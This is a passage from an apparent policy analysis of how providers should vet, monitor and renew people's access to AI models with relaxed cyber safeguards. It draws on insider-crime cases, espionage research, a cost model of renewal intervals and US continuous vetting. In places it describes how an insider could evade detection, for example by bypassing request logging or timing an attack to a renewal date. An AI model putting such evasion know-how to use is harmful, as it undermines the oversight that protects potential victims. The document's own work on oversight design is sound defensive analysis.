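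Goldberg and Martin each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims*, and a judge sentenced them to four years in prison in spring 2026. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July 2026. According to the Department of Justice, while negotiating on behalf of five victims, he had also sold the attackers details of the victims' insurance limits and bargaining positions without his employer's knowledge.

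Debt also appears in this case, on somewhat better evidence than in Williams's. CyberScoop reports from court records that Goldberg allegedly told the FBI in June 2025 that an accomplice had recruited him and that he had carried out the attacks to get out of debt. The interview took place before his arrest, when he had less reason to think about sentencing, though the public version is still the authorities' account. A credit check might have revealed the debt, but not the accomplice's offer of a criminal way to pay it off.

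Martin's history fits the premise less well. DigitalMint hired him after the conspiracy had begun, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. The department does not say when he joined the conspiracy. He may have been planning attacks when he applied for the job, or Martino may have drawn him in once they were colleagues. If he was already involved when DigitalMint hired him, he was a risk from the start rather than becoming one later.

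The men probably kept their jobs for a long time after the first attack. The conspiracy began in April 2023, and the FBI interviewed Goldberg 26 months later. Sygnia said it fired him as soon as it learned of the situation, but gave no date. DigitalMint said after the October 2025 indictment that nobody potentially involved had worked there in more than four months.

DigitalMint also said that the attacks took place outside its systems. An employer that monitored only its own network would have had little chance of noticing them. An AI provider would be in much the same position if a holder used the approved account properly at work and committed crimes with other tools. The provider's logs would contain no suspicious requests, even though the holder had become unreliable.

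### A clearance holder whose superiors had warned him

Jack Teixeira's superiors, by contrast, had clear warning signs. Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard, maintained classified workstations at a base in Massachusetts. The military gave him a Top Secret clearance in 2021, and from about January 2022 he shared classified material on Discord, a chat platform. The US Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes hundreds of searches for classified documents that had nothing to do with his duties. His superiors warned him twice, telling him not to take notes on classified intelligence and to stop his "deep dives" into it. He carried on until his arrest in April 2023, about 15 months after the leaks began.

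The U.S. Air Force's inspector general investigated the unit separately from the criminal case. *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* reports that people there knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks. They still had reason to question why he wanted the intelligence, and perhaps to suspend his access while they did so.

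Some of the weaknesses the inspector general found were organisational. The unit had inconsistent rules for reporting security incidents and too little supervision of night shifts, and someone had failed to pass on the results of the field investigation for a security clearance. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, and the wing's commander lost his post.

The inspector general also criticised the unit for confusing access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. Teixeira needed access to the workstations to repair them, but he did not need to read the intelligence on them. Similarly, a list of approved AI users would look correct even if a tester were using the model on systems outside the approved project.

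It is hard to say what changed in Teixeira after his vetting. The leaks began within about a year of his clearance, and the Justice Department attributes them to a wish to impress anonymous friends online, with no mention of debt or crisis. The original approval may have been a mistake. A renewal several years later would have come too late, but a firm response to his searches could have ended the leaks much sooner.

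### Comparing the five men

The table compares what each man's employer could have learned and how long he stayed in his position. The durations for the three ransomware offenders are estimates because their employers have not published exact dates.

| Person | What changed | Who knew | Where evidence existed | Time in place after the misconduct began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Stress, depression and money troubles, by his account; expensive tastes, according to prosecutors | His wife saw the strain; the buyer knew of the sales | Possibly network logs; bank deposits | 40 months |
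| Goldberg | Debt and an accomplice's offer, by his alleged confession | His accomplices | Possibly credit records; cryptocurrency payments | Probably about two years |
| Martino | No public explanation beyond the money | His accomplices and the BlackCat attackers he sold information to | Payments from attackers; his contacts with them | Up to about two years |
| Martin | Unclear; he may have joined the plot before he was hired | His accomplices | Cryptocurrency payments | Up to about two years |
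| Teixeira | No clear change; he wanted to impress online friends | Superiors knew of the searches; online contacts saw the leaks | Search records and two warnings | About 15 months |

Williams's case is the strongest support for the premise that people can become risks after they are vetted. He had worked for Trenchant or its predecessor for about six years before he contacted the Russian broker, and nobody has reported earlier thefts, but the public record does not establish when he first thought of selling. Goldberg's alleged debt also suggests a later change, but Sygnia has not said when it hired him or what his finances were then. Martin and Teixeira may have been poor risks from the start. The five cases therefore justify checking people again, but they do not show that most offenders become risks only after approval.

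In all of these cases except Teixeira's, family members and accomplices knew things that the employer could not easily have learned, and an AI provider would have been even less likely to learn them. In Teixeira's case, the people who had the information did too little with it. None of the published accounts describes one of these men using his employer's systems after losing his job, so the delays came from noticing the problem and deciding how to respond rather than from closing accounts.

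### What larger collections of cases add

Five cases are far too few to show how often something happens. The best-known American collection of cases belongs to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which studies how people betray trust. The US government set it up after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, who had betrayed the Navy for 20 years.

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used published sources to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, including attempts and conspiracies to spy. Herbig divided them into three groups by when they began, and treated the 67 who started in 1990 or later as the best guide to the present.

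About three-quarters of those 67 passed information, and the authorities stopped the rest before they could. Sixty per cent volunteered and 40% were recruited. Family or friends brought in 40% of the recruits, and foreign intelligence services brought in the rest. A personal approach like the one Goldberg described is therefore fairly common among spies too. It is hard for an employer to detect, since the recruiter may be someone the employee already sees every week.

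Money was a less common motive than the Williams and Goldberg cases might suggest. It was a motive for 28% of the recent group, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s, and 68% of the recent group received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22%. A recheck that looked only for debt would do little to find people who acted out of loyalty to another country or resentment of their employer.

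Part of that shift may come from how the authorities define espionage. Classic espionage, passing controlled information to a foreign government, accounts for 78% of the recent group and about 95% of the earlier ones. The rest includes leaks and breaches of export controls, which the authorities increasingly treat as espionage. People who leak documents often have different motives from those who sell them, so the average could have moved even if traditional spies had not changed.

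Herbig's headline findings do not include how many people decided to spy after they were hired, which is the number that matters most here. The split between volunteers and recruits does not show this, because a volunteer may have applied for the job in order to spy or may have thought of it 15 years later. Herbig also found that a growing proportion of offenders held no security clearance, so the clearance system's rechecks did not cover some of them.

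### The critical-path model

Other researchers have tried to describe how someone becomes an insider threat. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in 2015 in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Shaw and Sellers looked for recurring factors in academic studies and detailed case reports. The resulting model is based on earlier cases rather than a new sample, so it does not provide its own rate of offending.

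The critical pathway to insider risk begins with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, psychiatric problems or risky social contacts. Stress then adds to the risk, and the person starts to behave in ways that worry other people. The organisation may respond badly, perhaps by ignoring the behaviour or making a grievance worse. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, from the British security research centre CREST, also includes the "crime scripts" that accompany insiders' actions. CREST lists a 2006 study by Band and colleagues among the work that developed the model. That study came from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects cases of insider sabotage, theft and fraud.

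Teixeira closely fits the later part of this path, because his superiors noticed his worrying behaviour and their response failed to stop him. Williams fits the part about stress if his letter is truthful, but public accounts report no worrying behaviour at work before he began stealing. The model would therefore have been much less useful to a manager at Trenchant in 2022 than to one in Teixeira's unit.

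The model allows for stress or a bad response from the organisation to affect someone at several points along the path, and for other factors to reduce the risk. This flexibility is realistic, but it also makes the model easy to fit to almost any offender's life after the event. An analyst can sensibly use the model to decide what to ask about, but it doesn't give a provider the probability that a particular holder will misuse a grant.

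One important implication of the model for access programmes is that a sponsor's response can change the outcome. A sponsor that hears of a holder's money troubles could offer help or move the person to less sensitive work for a while. If it removes access after every disclosure, holders will probably disclose less.

### Why most warning signs are false alarms

Researchers who compile insider cases start with people who offended and look back for debt, stress or conflict at work, whereas providers want to know whether an access holder who is in debt will offend.

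Suppose a programme has 10,000 holders, of whom five will eventually sell their access. One holder in ten has serious money trouble, including three of the five future offenders. Only three of the 1,000 holders with money trouble will therefore sell their access, yet a study of the offenders would find that 60% had money trouble, which could make it look like a strong warning sign.

The provider, however, would see 1,000 holders in financial trouble, and 997 of them would do nothing wrong. Holders in financial trouble would be about 13 times as likely to misuse their access as everyone else (3 in 1,000 against 2 in 9,000). If the provider revoked access from all 1,000, it would cut off those 997 and still miss two of the five offenders.

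With numbers like these, debt could justify a light recheck, such as confirming a holder's current project or looking more closely at recent use, but not revocation by itself. The real numbers might be better or worse, and nobody has published them for AI access programmes.

To estimate them, researchers would need a comparison group of people in similar jobs, with similar troubles, who never offended. Studies of offenders alone lack this group. They may also exaggerate how common the troubles are, because investigators search an offender's life for explanations far more closely than they would a colleague's, and some defendants have a reason to emphasise hardship.

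Another bias comes from who gets caught. Williams left contracts and payment records, and his stolen code turned up with another broker. A more careful seller might never appear in a case collection. The 40 months he remained in place may therefore understate how long a successful insider lasts, since undetected insiders have no end date.

### Insiders at the AI companies

AI companies' employees may have access through their jobs to stronger capabilities than any customer has. Some will need to train or test versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

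There is very little public evidence about how often vetted people misuse their access to dangerous AI capabilities. There appears to be no public record of an AI company employee being convicted of using an internal model with reduced safeguards to attack others. This is weak reassurance, because the strongest models are only months old, relatively few people have used them internally, and a company that dismissed someone for misuse might prefer not to publicise it. Misuse can also go unnoticed for years, as it did at Trenchant.

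Williams is probably the closest comparison to an employee who misuses access to a dangerous AI model. He worked for Trenchant, a company that made offensive cyber tools, his job gave him access to its most sensitive products, and he was senior enough to influence the inquiry into his own thefts. Misuse of an AI model could be harder to notice. Williams copied exploits that Trenchant already owned, so the company could recognise its code when it surfaced elsewhere. If an employee asked a model for a new exploit, nobody else at the company would have seen it, and nothing would appear to be missing.

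In another respect it could be easier to detect, because the employee would have to send requests to the model, and the company could record them. Those records would help only if the employee could not alter them or bypass the logging. An AI company should therefore put people who do not report to the users concerned in charge of the logs and any investigation that uses them. This is at least as necessary for senior researchers and administrators as for junior staff, since senior researchers and administrators are more likely to have access like Williams's.

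Employers have some advantages over a provider with a distant customer, since a manager may notice that a researcher has become isolated or started unexplained work. Yet Trenchant saw Williams every working day and promoted him two and a half years after he began selling its code.

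## Renewal dates: how long an approval should last

When Trenchant's managers promoted Williams, they in effect decided again to trust him. A renewal date for access to an AI model could fail in the same way. Its protection depends on what the reviewer checks and on what happens if nobody makes a decision.

### What happens when nobody answers

Suppose a provider e-mails a sponsor each January to ask whether its team still needs access. Under *lapse by default*, access stops on a set date unless the sponsor applies to continue and the provider agrees. Only this arrangement is renewal in the strict sense. Under *continuation by default*, the provider carries out or invites a review, but access continues unless somebody objects. The weakest version of this is a reminder to check the list of users, which the sponsor can ignore without consequence.

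Suppose Joanne Pike's old company never removed her from the workspace after she resigned, and the administrator is on leave when the January e-mail arrives. If access lapses, the whole testing team loses it, somebody complains, and the company has to send the provider an up-to-date list. If access continues by default, Pike stays on the list for another year. If the e-mail is only a reminder, the result is the same, except that the provider has no record of a review.

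Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to letting approvals continue by default. Anthropic did not make existing members apply again when it moved the programme to three tiers. The move would have been a convenient time to recheck older approvals, but a recheck would also have put every existing member in the application queue at once, just as new applicants were arriving.

### The argument for letting access lapse

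The case for lapse by default rests on four premises.

1. Grounds of trust often fail without the provider hearing about it.
2. The people who do hear about it have little reason to tell the provider.
3. If access will otherwise stop, somebody who wants to keep it has to come forward and show that the grounds still hold.
4. Stopping a good user's access by mistake does less harm than leaving a bad user's access in place.

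The published programme rules and the insider cases support the first two premises fairly well. The third is weaker than it looks. A lapse date removes people who have stopped paying attention, such as a tester who changed jobs or a firm that closed, but someone who is selling access has every reason to fill in the renewal form on the first day. Lapse by default therefore mainly clears out forgotten grants. This is still worth doing, because a thief who takes over a forgotten account can use it for a long time before its owner notices.

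A renewal can catch a dishonest holder only if it includes a check that the holder cannot pass by lying. A holder can lie in answer to "Do you still need this access?" Asking a bug-bounty hunter for a recent report that a software company has accepted might at least catch one who has stopped doing the work.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the holder. A researcher who loses access for a week may lose only a week's research, but losing access for that long could be very damaging for a hospital's security team in the middle of a ransomware attack.

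### Losing access during an incident

An approval could expire during an attack, when the defenders will not be reading e-mails about renewal. A criminal who knew a sponsor's renewal date might even time an attack for that week. A badly designed lapse could therefore take the tool away from the people the programme is meant to help.

Regaining access can also be slow. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user says that OpenAI removed their cyber access in July 2026 only because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The user then got stuck on a message to retry verification, and says that support staff could not override the result. This is one person's report, and it concerns a lapsed subscription rather than a missed renewal, but it shows how an interruption that should take minutes to fix can last longer.

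Staggering individual users' renewal dates would limit the damage from a missed renewal. If a sponsor has 60 testers and five come up for renewal each month, one missed e-mail cannot cut off the whole team. The organisation's own grant still needs a renewal date, and everyone's access depends on that grant, so the provider should warn more than one person at the organisation before it expires.

A grace period, in which access continues for a fixed time after the deadline, solves more of the problem, but it has to be longer than the provider takes to decide. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation together with the US government. If renewals took as long as first applications,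 a 14-day grace period would be more than enough for Defense Access, the lowest tier, but too short for Specialized Access, the highest.

The sponsor may be slow as well. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) describes asking a US university whether a research group could use a 25-seat AI workspace it had been awarded. The university required staff to contact its IT service even about free AI tools. The request produced an automatic ticket but no substantive answer within 18 days. This is a single case, reported by the person who was waiting, but with the same delay, a renewal that needed the university's signature would have outlasted a two-week grace period.

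If the sponsor applied on time, the fairest rule is probably to continue access until the provider decides, so that the provider bears the risk of its own backlog. The provider should cap the extension, because otherwise a long queue would let approvals continue by default when they are meant to lapse. A sponsor that did not apply on time could first drop to a lower tier, keeping help with incident response and malware analysis and losing only the offensive work. Anthropic already does something like this for new applicants, giving them a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one.

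A 14-day grace period at renewal lets a forgotten user keep access for up to 14 days longer. That seems reasonable for a holder who has merely failed to reply, but there is no need to offer the grace period to a holder who has replied and failed the check.

### A model of the interval

How often an approval should be renewed depends on a few quantities that people can at least debate separately. Suppose that a holder's grounds of trust fail at a rate of λ per year. The provider checks them every T years, at a cost of c per check, including the sponsor's time. Each check catches an existing failure with probability q. An undetected failure costs h per year on average.

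A failure can happen at any point between two checks, so the wait until the next one averages T/2. If that check misses the failure, it continues for another T years, until the following check. It takes 1/q checks on average to catch something that each check has a chance q of catching, which means 1/q − 1 misses. Adding up the waiting time gives:

mean exposure time = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

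This assumes that access stops as soon as the check catches the failure. One holder's total yearly cost is the cost of the checks plus the expected harm:

c/T + λhT(1/q − 1/2)

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T* = √(c / (λh(1/q − 1/2)))

The numbers in this example are invented. λ is 0.15, so roughly one holder in seven changes jobs or otherwise loses a ground of trust each year. h is $20,000, which could represent a 1-in-500 yearly chance of an incident costing $10 million, since most people whose grounds have failed will do no harm. A check costs $200, and we assume at first that it catches every lost ground (q = 1). The cheapest interval is then about 4.4 months.

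| Time between checks | Checks, per holder per year | Expected harm, per holder per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2,400 | $125 | $2,525 |
| 3 months | $800 | $375 | $1,175 |
| 4.4 months | $548 | $548 | $1,095 |
| 6 months | $400 | $750 | $1,150 |
| 1 year | $200 | $1,500 | $1,700 |
| 3 years | $67 | $4,500 | $4,567 |

The figures in the last row are somewhat too high because the formula counts a holder who has already failed as able to fail again. The error makes little difference over short intervals.

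Any renewal interval from three to six months costs within about 8% of the minimum, so the choice between four months and five matters little. On these numbers, monthly checks are worse than yearly ones because they prevent a further $1,375 of expected harm but cost $2,200 more.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows h. The square root reduces the effect of errors in h, but an estimate of harm that is 100 times too low still makes the interval ten times too long. If an undetected failure really costs $2 million a year, the provider should check every 13 days. The formula cannot settle the interval for a real programme, and is more useful for working out what should change the interval and by how much.

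A stronger model is one such change. If a new release makes misuse four times as harmful, the best interval between renewals halves, even if the holders haven't changed. This is a good argument for tying some renewals to new models as well as to the calendar, as OpenAI in effect does with GPT-6 Cyber.

The model should also include the cost of wrongly cutting people off. If 2% of good holders miss each renewal by accident, and each lapse costs $10,000 in lost work, the average cost of a check rises by $200. That doubles the cost and lengthens the best interval from 4.4 to 6.2 months. A grace period that prevented most of these lapses would let the provider check more often for the same money.

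Renewal does almost nothing to protect against a stolen account. Even monthly checks would leave a thief with about two weeks of access on average, so protection against theft has to come from sign-in rules and short-lived keys. Replacing a key every week does not count as renewal, because nobody decides whether its owner should still have one.

### What an employer's report is worth

In the worked example, the provider learns about a change of job only by checking. Suppose instead that the sponsor's personnel system automatically reports 95% of job changes to the provider immediately. If job changes are the only way that grounds fail, the λ used in the formula falls from 0.15 to 0.0075, and the best interval rises from 4.4 months to about 20.

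That is a large saving, but it depends on the assumption about job changes. If job changes make up two-thirds of the failures, the messages do nothing about the other third, which come from things such as debt or a new loyalty, and the best interval rises only to about seven months.

So a provider that has good information about one ground should not relax its checks on the others. If an employer reliably tells the provider when a holder leaves, the provider no longer needs to check at renewal whether the holder still works there. It can spend the $200 on checking whether the holder's current work needs the access, or whether the sponsor has any new concern about them. Independent researchers have no employer to do this, so shorter intervals make more sense for them.

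### Why repeating a weak check disappoints

The example has so far assumed that every check catches every failure. That might be nearly right for employment, which a call to the personnel office can confirm, but it is far too optimistic for reliability. If a yearly check catches only one failure in five (q = 0.2), mean exposure time is 4.5 years, compared with six months if it catches them all.

Taken literally, the formula then gives a shorter interval between checks, about six weeks. The total cost is roughly $3,290 per holder per year, three times the cost with a perfect check. With the same λ and h, a provider could pay up to $1,800 for each perfect check before the yearly total exceeded that of the $200 check that catches a fifth, so improving a weak check may be a better use of money than repeating it.

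Even this overstates how much repeating the weak check helps, because the formula treats each attempt as independent of the last. In practice, a repeated check tends to miss the same people for the same reason. A credit search that missed Williams in 2022 would probably have missed him in 2023 and 2024 as well.

If each yearly check had an independent one-in-five chance of catching a failure, five checks would catch 67% of failures. At the other extreme, the check might always catch the same visible fifth of failures and never catch the rest. It would then still have caught only 20% after five years, even if it were run every six weeks. In the other 80% of cases, people would keep their access for as long as the grant lasted.

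The truth probably lies between these cases, and the average chance of detection is still misleading there. Suppose half of all failures have a 35% chance of being detected at each check, and the other half have a 5% chance. The average is again 20%, but with yearly checks the mean exposure time is about 11 years instead of 4.5, because the failures that are harder to detect last so long.

A provider therefore gains more from changing the renewal check than from repeating the same one. One renewal might ask for evidence of recent work, the next might ask a second person at the sponsor to confirm the holder's project, and another might compare the holder's requests with the purpose on the application. Each check would miss some people, but the provider has less reason to expect them all to miss the same ones.

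### Managers who approve without reading

Companies already review who has access to their own systems. Typically a manager receives a list of names and permissions and has to approve or remove each one. People who run these reviews often complain that managers rubber-stamp the list, approving all of it without reading it. How often this happens will vary by company, so a provider should not assume a particular rate for its sponsors.

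Managers have understandable reasons to press "approve all". Removing someone who needed the access brings a complaint the same afternoon, while keeping someone who should have gone usually has no consequences, or has ones that may come years later. The names may also mean little to the manager, especially if the permissions have technical labels. After several lists on which nothing was wrong, approving the next one without checking it seems sensible.

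In the model, rubber-stamping lowers q. If a manager spots every wrong name when reading the list but reads only one list in five, quarterly reviews give a mean exposure time of about 13.5 months. One careful review a year would reduce that to six months, although the quarterly reviews would look better in an audit.

The layout of the renewal form can also defeat the purpose of a lapse date. If "keep" is already selected for every name, the sponsor technically has to renew, but each user's access continues unless the sponsor objects. A better form would leave the choice blank and ask a question that requires knowledge of the person's work, such as which system they are currently testing. It would also show when each person last used the model, since a tester who has not used it for four months is an obvious candidate for removal.

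Shorter lists help too. Anthropic's user limits keep upper-tier reviews manageable, and a team's reviews don't all have to happen on the same day. But a large company could have hundreds of people with Defense Access, and there it might be wiser to ask only about those whose job title, team or pattern of use has changed.

A sponsor can measure its own q with fairly little effort. Before a review, its security team adds a few test accounts to the list that clearly should not have access, such as one in the name of a fictional former employee, and counts how many the managers remove. The test accounts must not work. If managers approve most of them, sending the list more often will not fix the problem.

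### How long approvals last in other fields

The closest regulated comparison may be access to *select agents*, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government controls. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that a laboratory may not give someone access to them until the government has approved that person after a security risk assessment. It counts a person as having access if they could get hold of an agent, even if they never do. By that standard, a tester with an approved account would have access even if they had never switched on the special model.

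A person's approval lasts at most three years, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) allowed five. The change cut the average time a problem would go undetected from two and a half years to a year and a half, assuming that only a repeat assessment could reveal the problem and that it was certain to do so.

Two other safeguards apply during the three years between renewals, which would otherwise be a long time to wait. The laboratory's responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance, must notify the authorities immediately when someone's access ends. The government can also limit or revoke an approval before it expires, for example when a federal agency reasonably suspects that the person is working for a foreign power. This arrangement resembles the example with the employer's messages, in which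 prompt reports of one kind of change made a longer interval reasonable.

The laboratory's own registration also lasts for at most three years, according to the eCFR. If the responsible official leaves, the laboratory must report it immediately, and it can keep its agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the government has approved. AI programmes could similarly make an upper-tier grant depend on a named person at the sponsor who keeps the list of users. That person's departure would prompt a review even if the grant was not yet due for renewal.

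Other fields use different periods. A British firearm certificate normally lasts five years, though the police can revoke it sooner. Banks have traditionally scheduled customer reviews based on risk, often every year for the riskiest customers and every few years for the others. Many are moving towards reviews triggered by an event, such as a change in a company's ownership or an unusual run of payments. The US security clearance system has also moved away from reinvestigations at fixed intervals.

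None of these periods shows how long approval to use an AI model should last. Regulators have to choose some number, and they can keep it for years without anyone testing it against another. A pathogen also stays in a freezer in a registered building, whereas an approved user may be able to reach a model from anywhere, and the model may be far more capable by the time the approval runs out. These differences favour intervals well below three years for the upper tiers, unless sponsors report changes quickly and reliably.

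### What AI programmes for researchers specify

Some AI programmes outside cybersecurity already use end dates. Lavinda examined the public terms, as of 19 September 2026, of ten schemes that give academic or non-profit researchers access to advanced models or computing power. Two separate AI-assisted readings agreed that six of the ten stated no duration. But nine set at least one condition for entry.

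Most of these schemes hand out ordinary seats or credits, so the missing dates are less worrying than they would be for a model with relaxed safeguards. Stated dates can also mislead. Lavinda records a one-year term for Anthropic's Team plan for scientists, but Anthropic's published terms describe 12 months of promotional pricing. The normal price then applies, without any review of whether the researchers are still trustworthy.

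The exception is Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which opens up biology work that its safeguards would otherwise block. According to Lavinda's data, standard grants last one year and high-risk ones about six months. These terms are much closer to renewal dates in the sense that matters here, and the shorter term for greater risk is consistent with the model. The data do not cover what an organisation has to show when its term runs out, so the six-month check could be thorough or a formality.

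Lavinda studied whether researchers manage to use the access they are given, not security, but two of the findings bear on renewal. Seven of the ten schemes reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven, depending on the reading, did not state who is responsible for how the access is used or for people the original applicant adds. A provider that wanted to renew such a grant might not know whether anyone was still using it, or whom to ask about the added users. Lavinda suggests recording whether the planned work is still active after a set time, such as 90 days. That record would also identify dormant grants that could lapse with little harm.

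Proposals for new access systems can also fail to specify how long an approval lasts. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system becomes more capable, with regulators running the tiers. For the most capable systems they want identified users, full logging and the power to revoke access, but they set no duration and no renewal. Their principle could also apply to time, with approvals for more dangerous systems expiring sooner.

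Anthropic appears to apply that idea in biology but not in cybersecurity. But its cyber tiers are only two months old, so even a yearly renewal would not be due yet.

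## Continuous vetting: what the US clearance system learned by dropping fixed reinvestigations

The US government has been rechecking trusted people for far longer than any AI company has. In October 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive post, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies used to recheck these people on fixed dates, much like the renewal dates an AI programme might set. They have now replaced nearly all of those scheduled checks with ongoing automated ones.

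### The five- and ten-year cycle

A security clearance is an official decision that someone is eligible to see classified information. Investigators look into the applicant's past, and an official called an adjudicator weighs what they find. Under *periodic reinvestigation*, the government repeated this work at fixed intervals, typically every five years for the most sensitive posts and every ten for the others.

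The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials from several agencies, leads vetting reform. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes problems with fixed reinvestigations. If someone got into trouble a year after an investigation, their agency might not find out for years. Each reinvestigation could also be expensive for the government and a burden on the person.

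Shorter intervals between reinvestigations would have uncovered trouble sooner, but investigators could not keep up with the work they already had. In 2015 a data breach exposed millions of background records and reduced the capacity of the main investigating agency. By 2018 that agency had about 725,000 open cases, and a Top Secret clearance took 411 days.

The reform, called Trusted Workforce 2.0, began that year. Agencies started enrolling people in *continuous vetting* in fiscal year 2020 and had enrolled the whole national security workforce by the end of 2022.

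### From a record match to a decision

Continuous vetting combines automated checks of public and government records, information from the person's own agency, and investigative steps triggered by a particular date or event. If police arrested a cleared engineer for drunk driving, the case would go through roughly four stages.

1. *Match.* A new arrest record matches the engineer's details, and the system produces an alert.
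2. *Validation.* Staff check that the record belongs to the engineer and not to a namesake, whether the agency already knew about the arrest, and whether it is serious enough to pursue.
3. *Investigation.* If questions remain, an investigator obtains the court papers or interviews the engineer.
4. *Decision.* An adjudicator decides whether the engineer should keep the clearance. One arrest might lead to a warning, while three might point to a drinking problem. The engineer can contest a decision to revoke.

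An early alert does not guarantee an early decision. The Energy Department now reinvestigates people only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable. At a March meeting of NISPPAC, a committee of government and contractor representatives, a department official said that Top Secret reinvestigations took an average of about 184 days to investigate and 150 to decide (NISPPAC, 2026). The department had only about 44 of them in the quarter reported, and the averages leave out the slowest tenth. At that pace, an alert that arrived on the day of an arrest could take 11 months to settle. The exposure time would then depend on whether the agency suspended access in the meantime.

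The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, requires agencies to report how long they take to validate an alert and then to remove the person's access. An AI provider could usefully record both times, along with the time between an event and the alert it triggers.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, hopes AI will speed up vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the matter to a human.

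### Arrest notices from the FBI

One source of alerts is Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back, which DCSA (2026) describes as a cornerstone of continuous vetting. The FBI keeps a cleared person's fingerprints on file and compares them with other prints in its database. If police later arrest that person and submit new prints, the FBI can notify the agency at once, without the agency having to run another search. A fingerprint match is also much less likely than a name match to identify the wrong person.

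DCSA began enrolling the wider population of defence contractors only on 1 April 2026. The first phase covers people whose fingerprints DCSA has received since May 2018. The second will cover people whose prints the FBI has held for other purposes since June 2010. DCSA has set no date for contractors with no prints on file. Employers must give their cleared staff the FBI's notices about the service, but the staff do not have to sign them.

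So the council counted the national security workforce as fully enrolled more than three years before most contractors could generate a Rap Back alert. Other criminal-record checks presumably covered them in the meantime, but "enrolled" evidently did not mean that every check was running. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) reports a worse gap among people in public-trust posts, which are less sensitive. DCSA's director confirmed that the agency was not continuously vetting everyone it had enrolled. An AI provider that bought a monitoring service could make the same mistake by counting the names on the account without testing whether a known event produces an alert.

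### What replaced the fixed dates

At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations to other agencies, though it will finish those already ordered. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June, the latest edition, says that DCSA will now enrol people in continuous vetting instead, with a few exceptions.

Scheduled reinvestigations fell from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026. This ended a much longer decline. The national security workforce had moved to continuous vetting by 2022, but some agencies had kept ordering reinvestigations they no longer needed.

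The system still has one fixed interval. In a May notice, DCSA (2026) ended reinvestigations for cleared contractors but told them to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. Contractors with Secret clearances will therefore fill in the form twice as often as under the old ten-year cycle.

The questionnaire can reveal things that no database holds, such as a close friendship with a foreign official. It depends on honest answers, but lying on it is a federal crime. An AI provider could ask people with access similar questions once a year, though someone who lied to a company would usually risk little more than losing the account.

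The government has therefore dropped the expensive periodic reinvestigation but kept a cheaper periodic check. This supports using a short renewal form alongside alerts in an AI programme. It gives less support to dropping renewal dates altogether, because no AI provider has anything like the government's access to records.

### How much earlier the alerts arrive

The main evidence for continuous vetting is the Defense Department's estimate that it now collects potentially adverse information three years earlier on average for people with Top Secret clearances, and seven years earlier for those with Secret clearances.

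Those time savings are larger than the simplest calculation would predict. If problems arise evenly through a reinvestigation cycle, they go undetected for half its length on average, which is two and a half years in a five-year cycle and five years in a ten-year cycle. Even an instant alert could not save more than that on average.

Part of the difference probably comes from the months or years that a reinvestigation took once it was due. For Secret clearances, another reason may be that many holders are young soldiers who have only just passed their first investigation. If trouble tends to come early in their service, the next reinvestigation would be more than five years away. Many of them would have left by then, so the old system would never have found the problem.

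The estimate is still limited evidence for AI programmes, for two reasons. It measures when the government collects information, which may be long before anyone loses access. It also covers all potentially adverse information, most of which has nothing to do with espionage or sabotage. The council has published no count of insiders whom continuous vetting stopped.

GAO's survey of 45 agencies adds modest evidence. The agencies named access to real-time information as the main benefit of the reforms. About 51% said they had become better at managing risk when bringing in new staff, 27% saw no change and 9% said they had become worse. These are the agencies' own opinions, and the percentages cover bringing in new staff, not monitoring existing staff.

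### How many alerts there are

Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, according to the end-of-2025 edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. An alert is "new" if neither the person nor anyone else had already reported the matter. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a DCSA official said in September that 948,000 contractors made up about a quarter of everyone enrolled. At that rate, the total enrollment of about 3.8 million people would produce roughly 43,000 new actionable alerts per quarter.

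The share of all alerts that were new is harder to determine, because the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for April to June charts new and previously reported alerts without giving numbers for either. That share would be very useful to AI providers. If most alerts repeated what holders or sponsors had already reported, a provider could get most of the benefit of continuous vetting from a reporting duty, without record checks.

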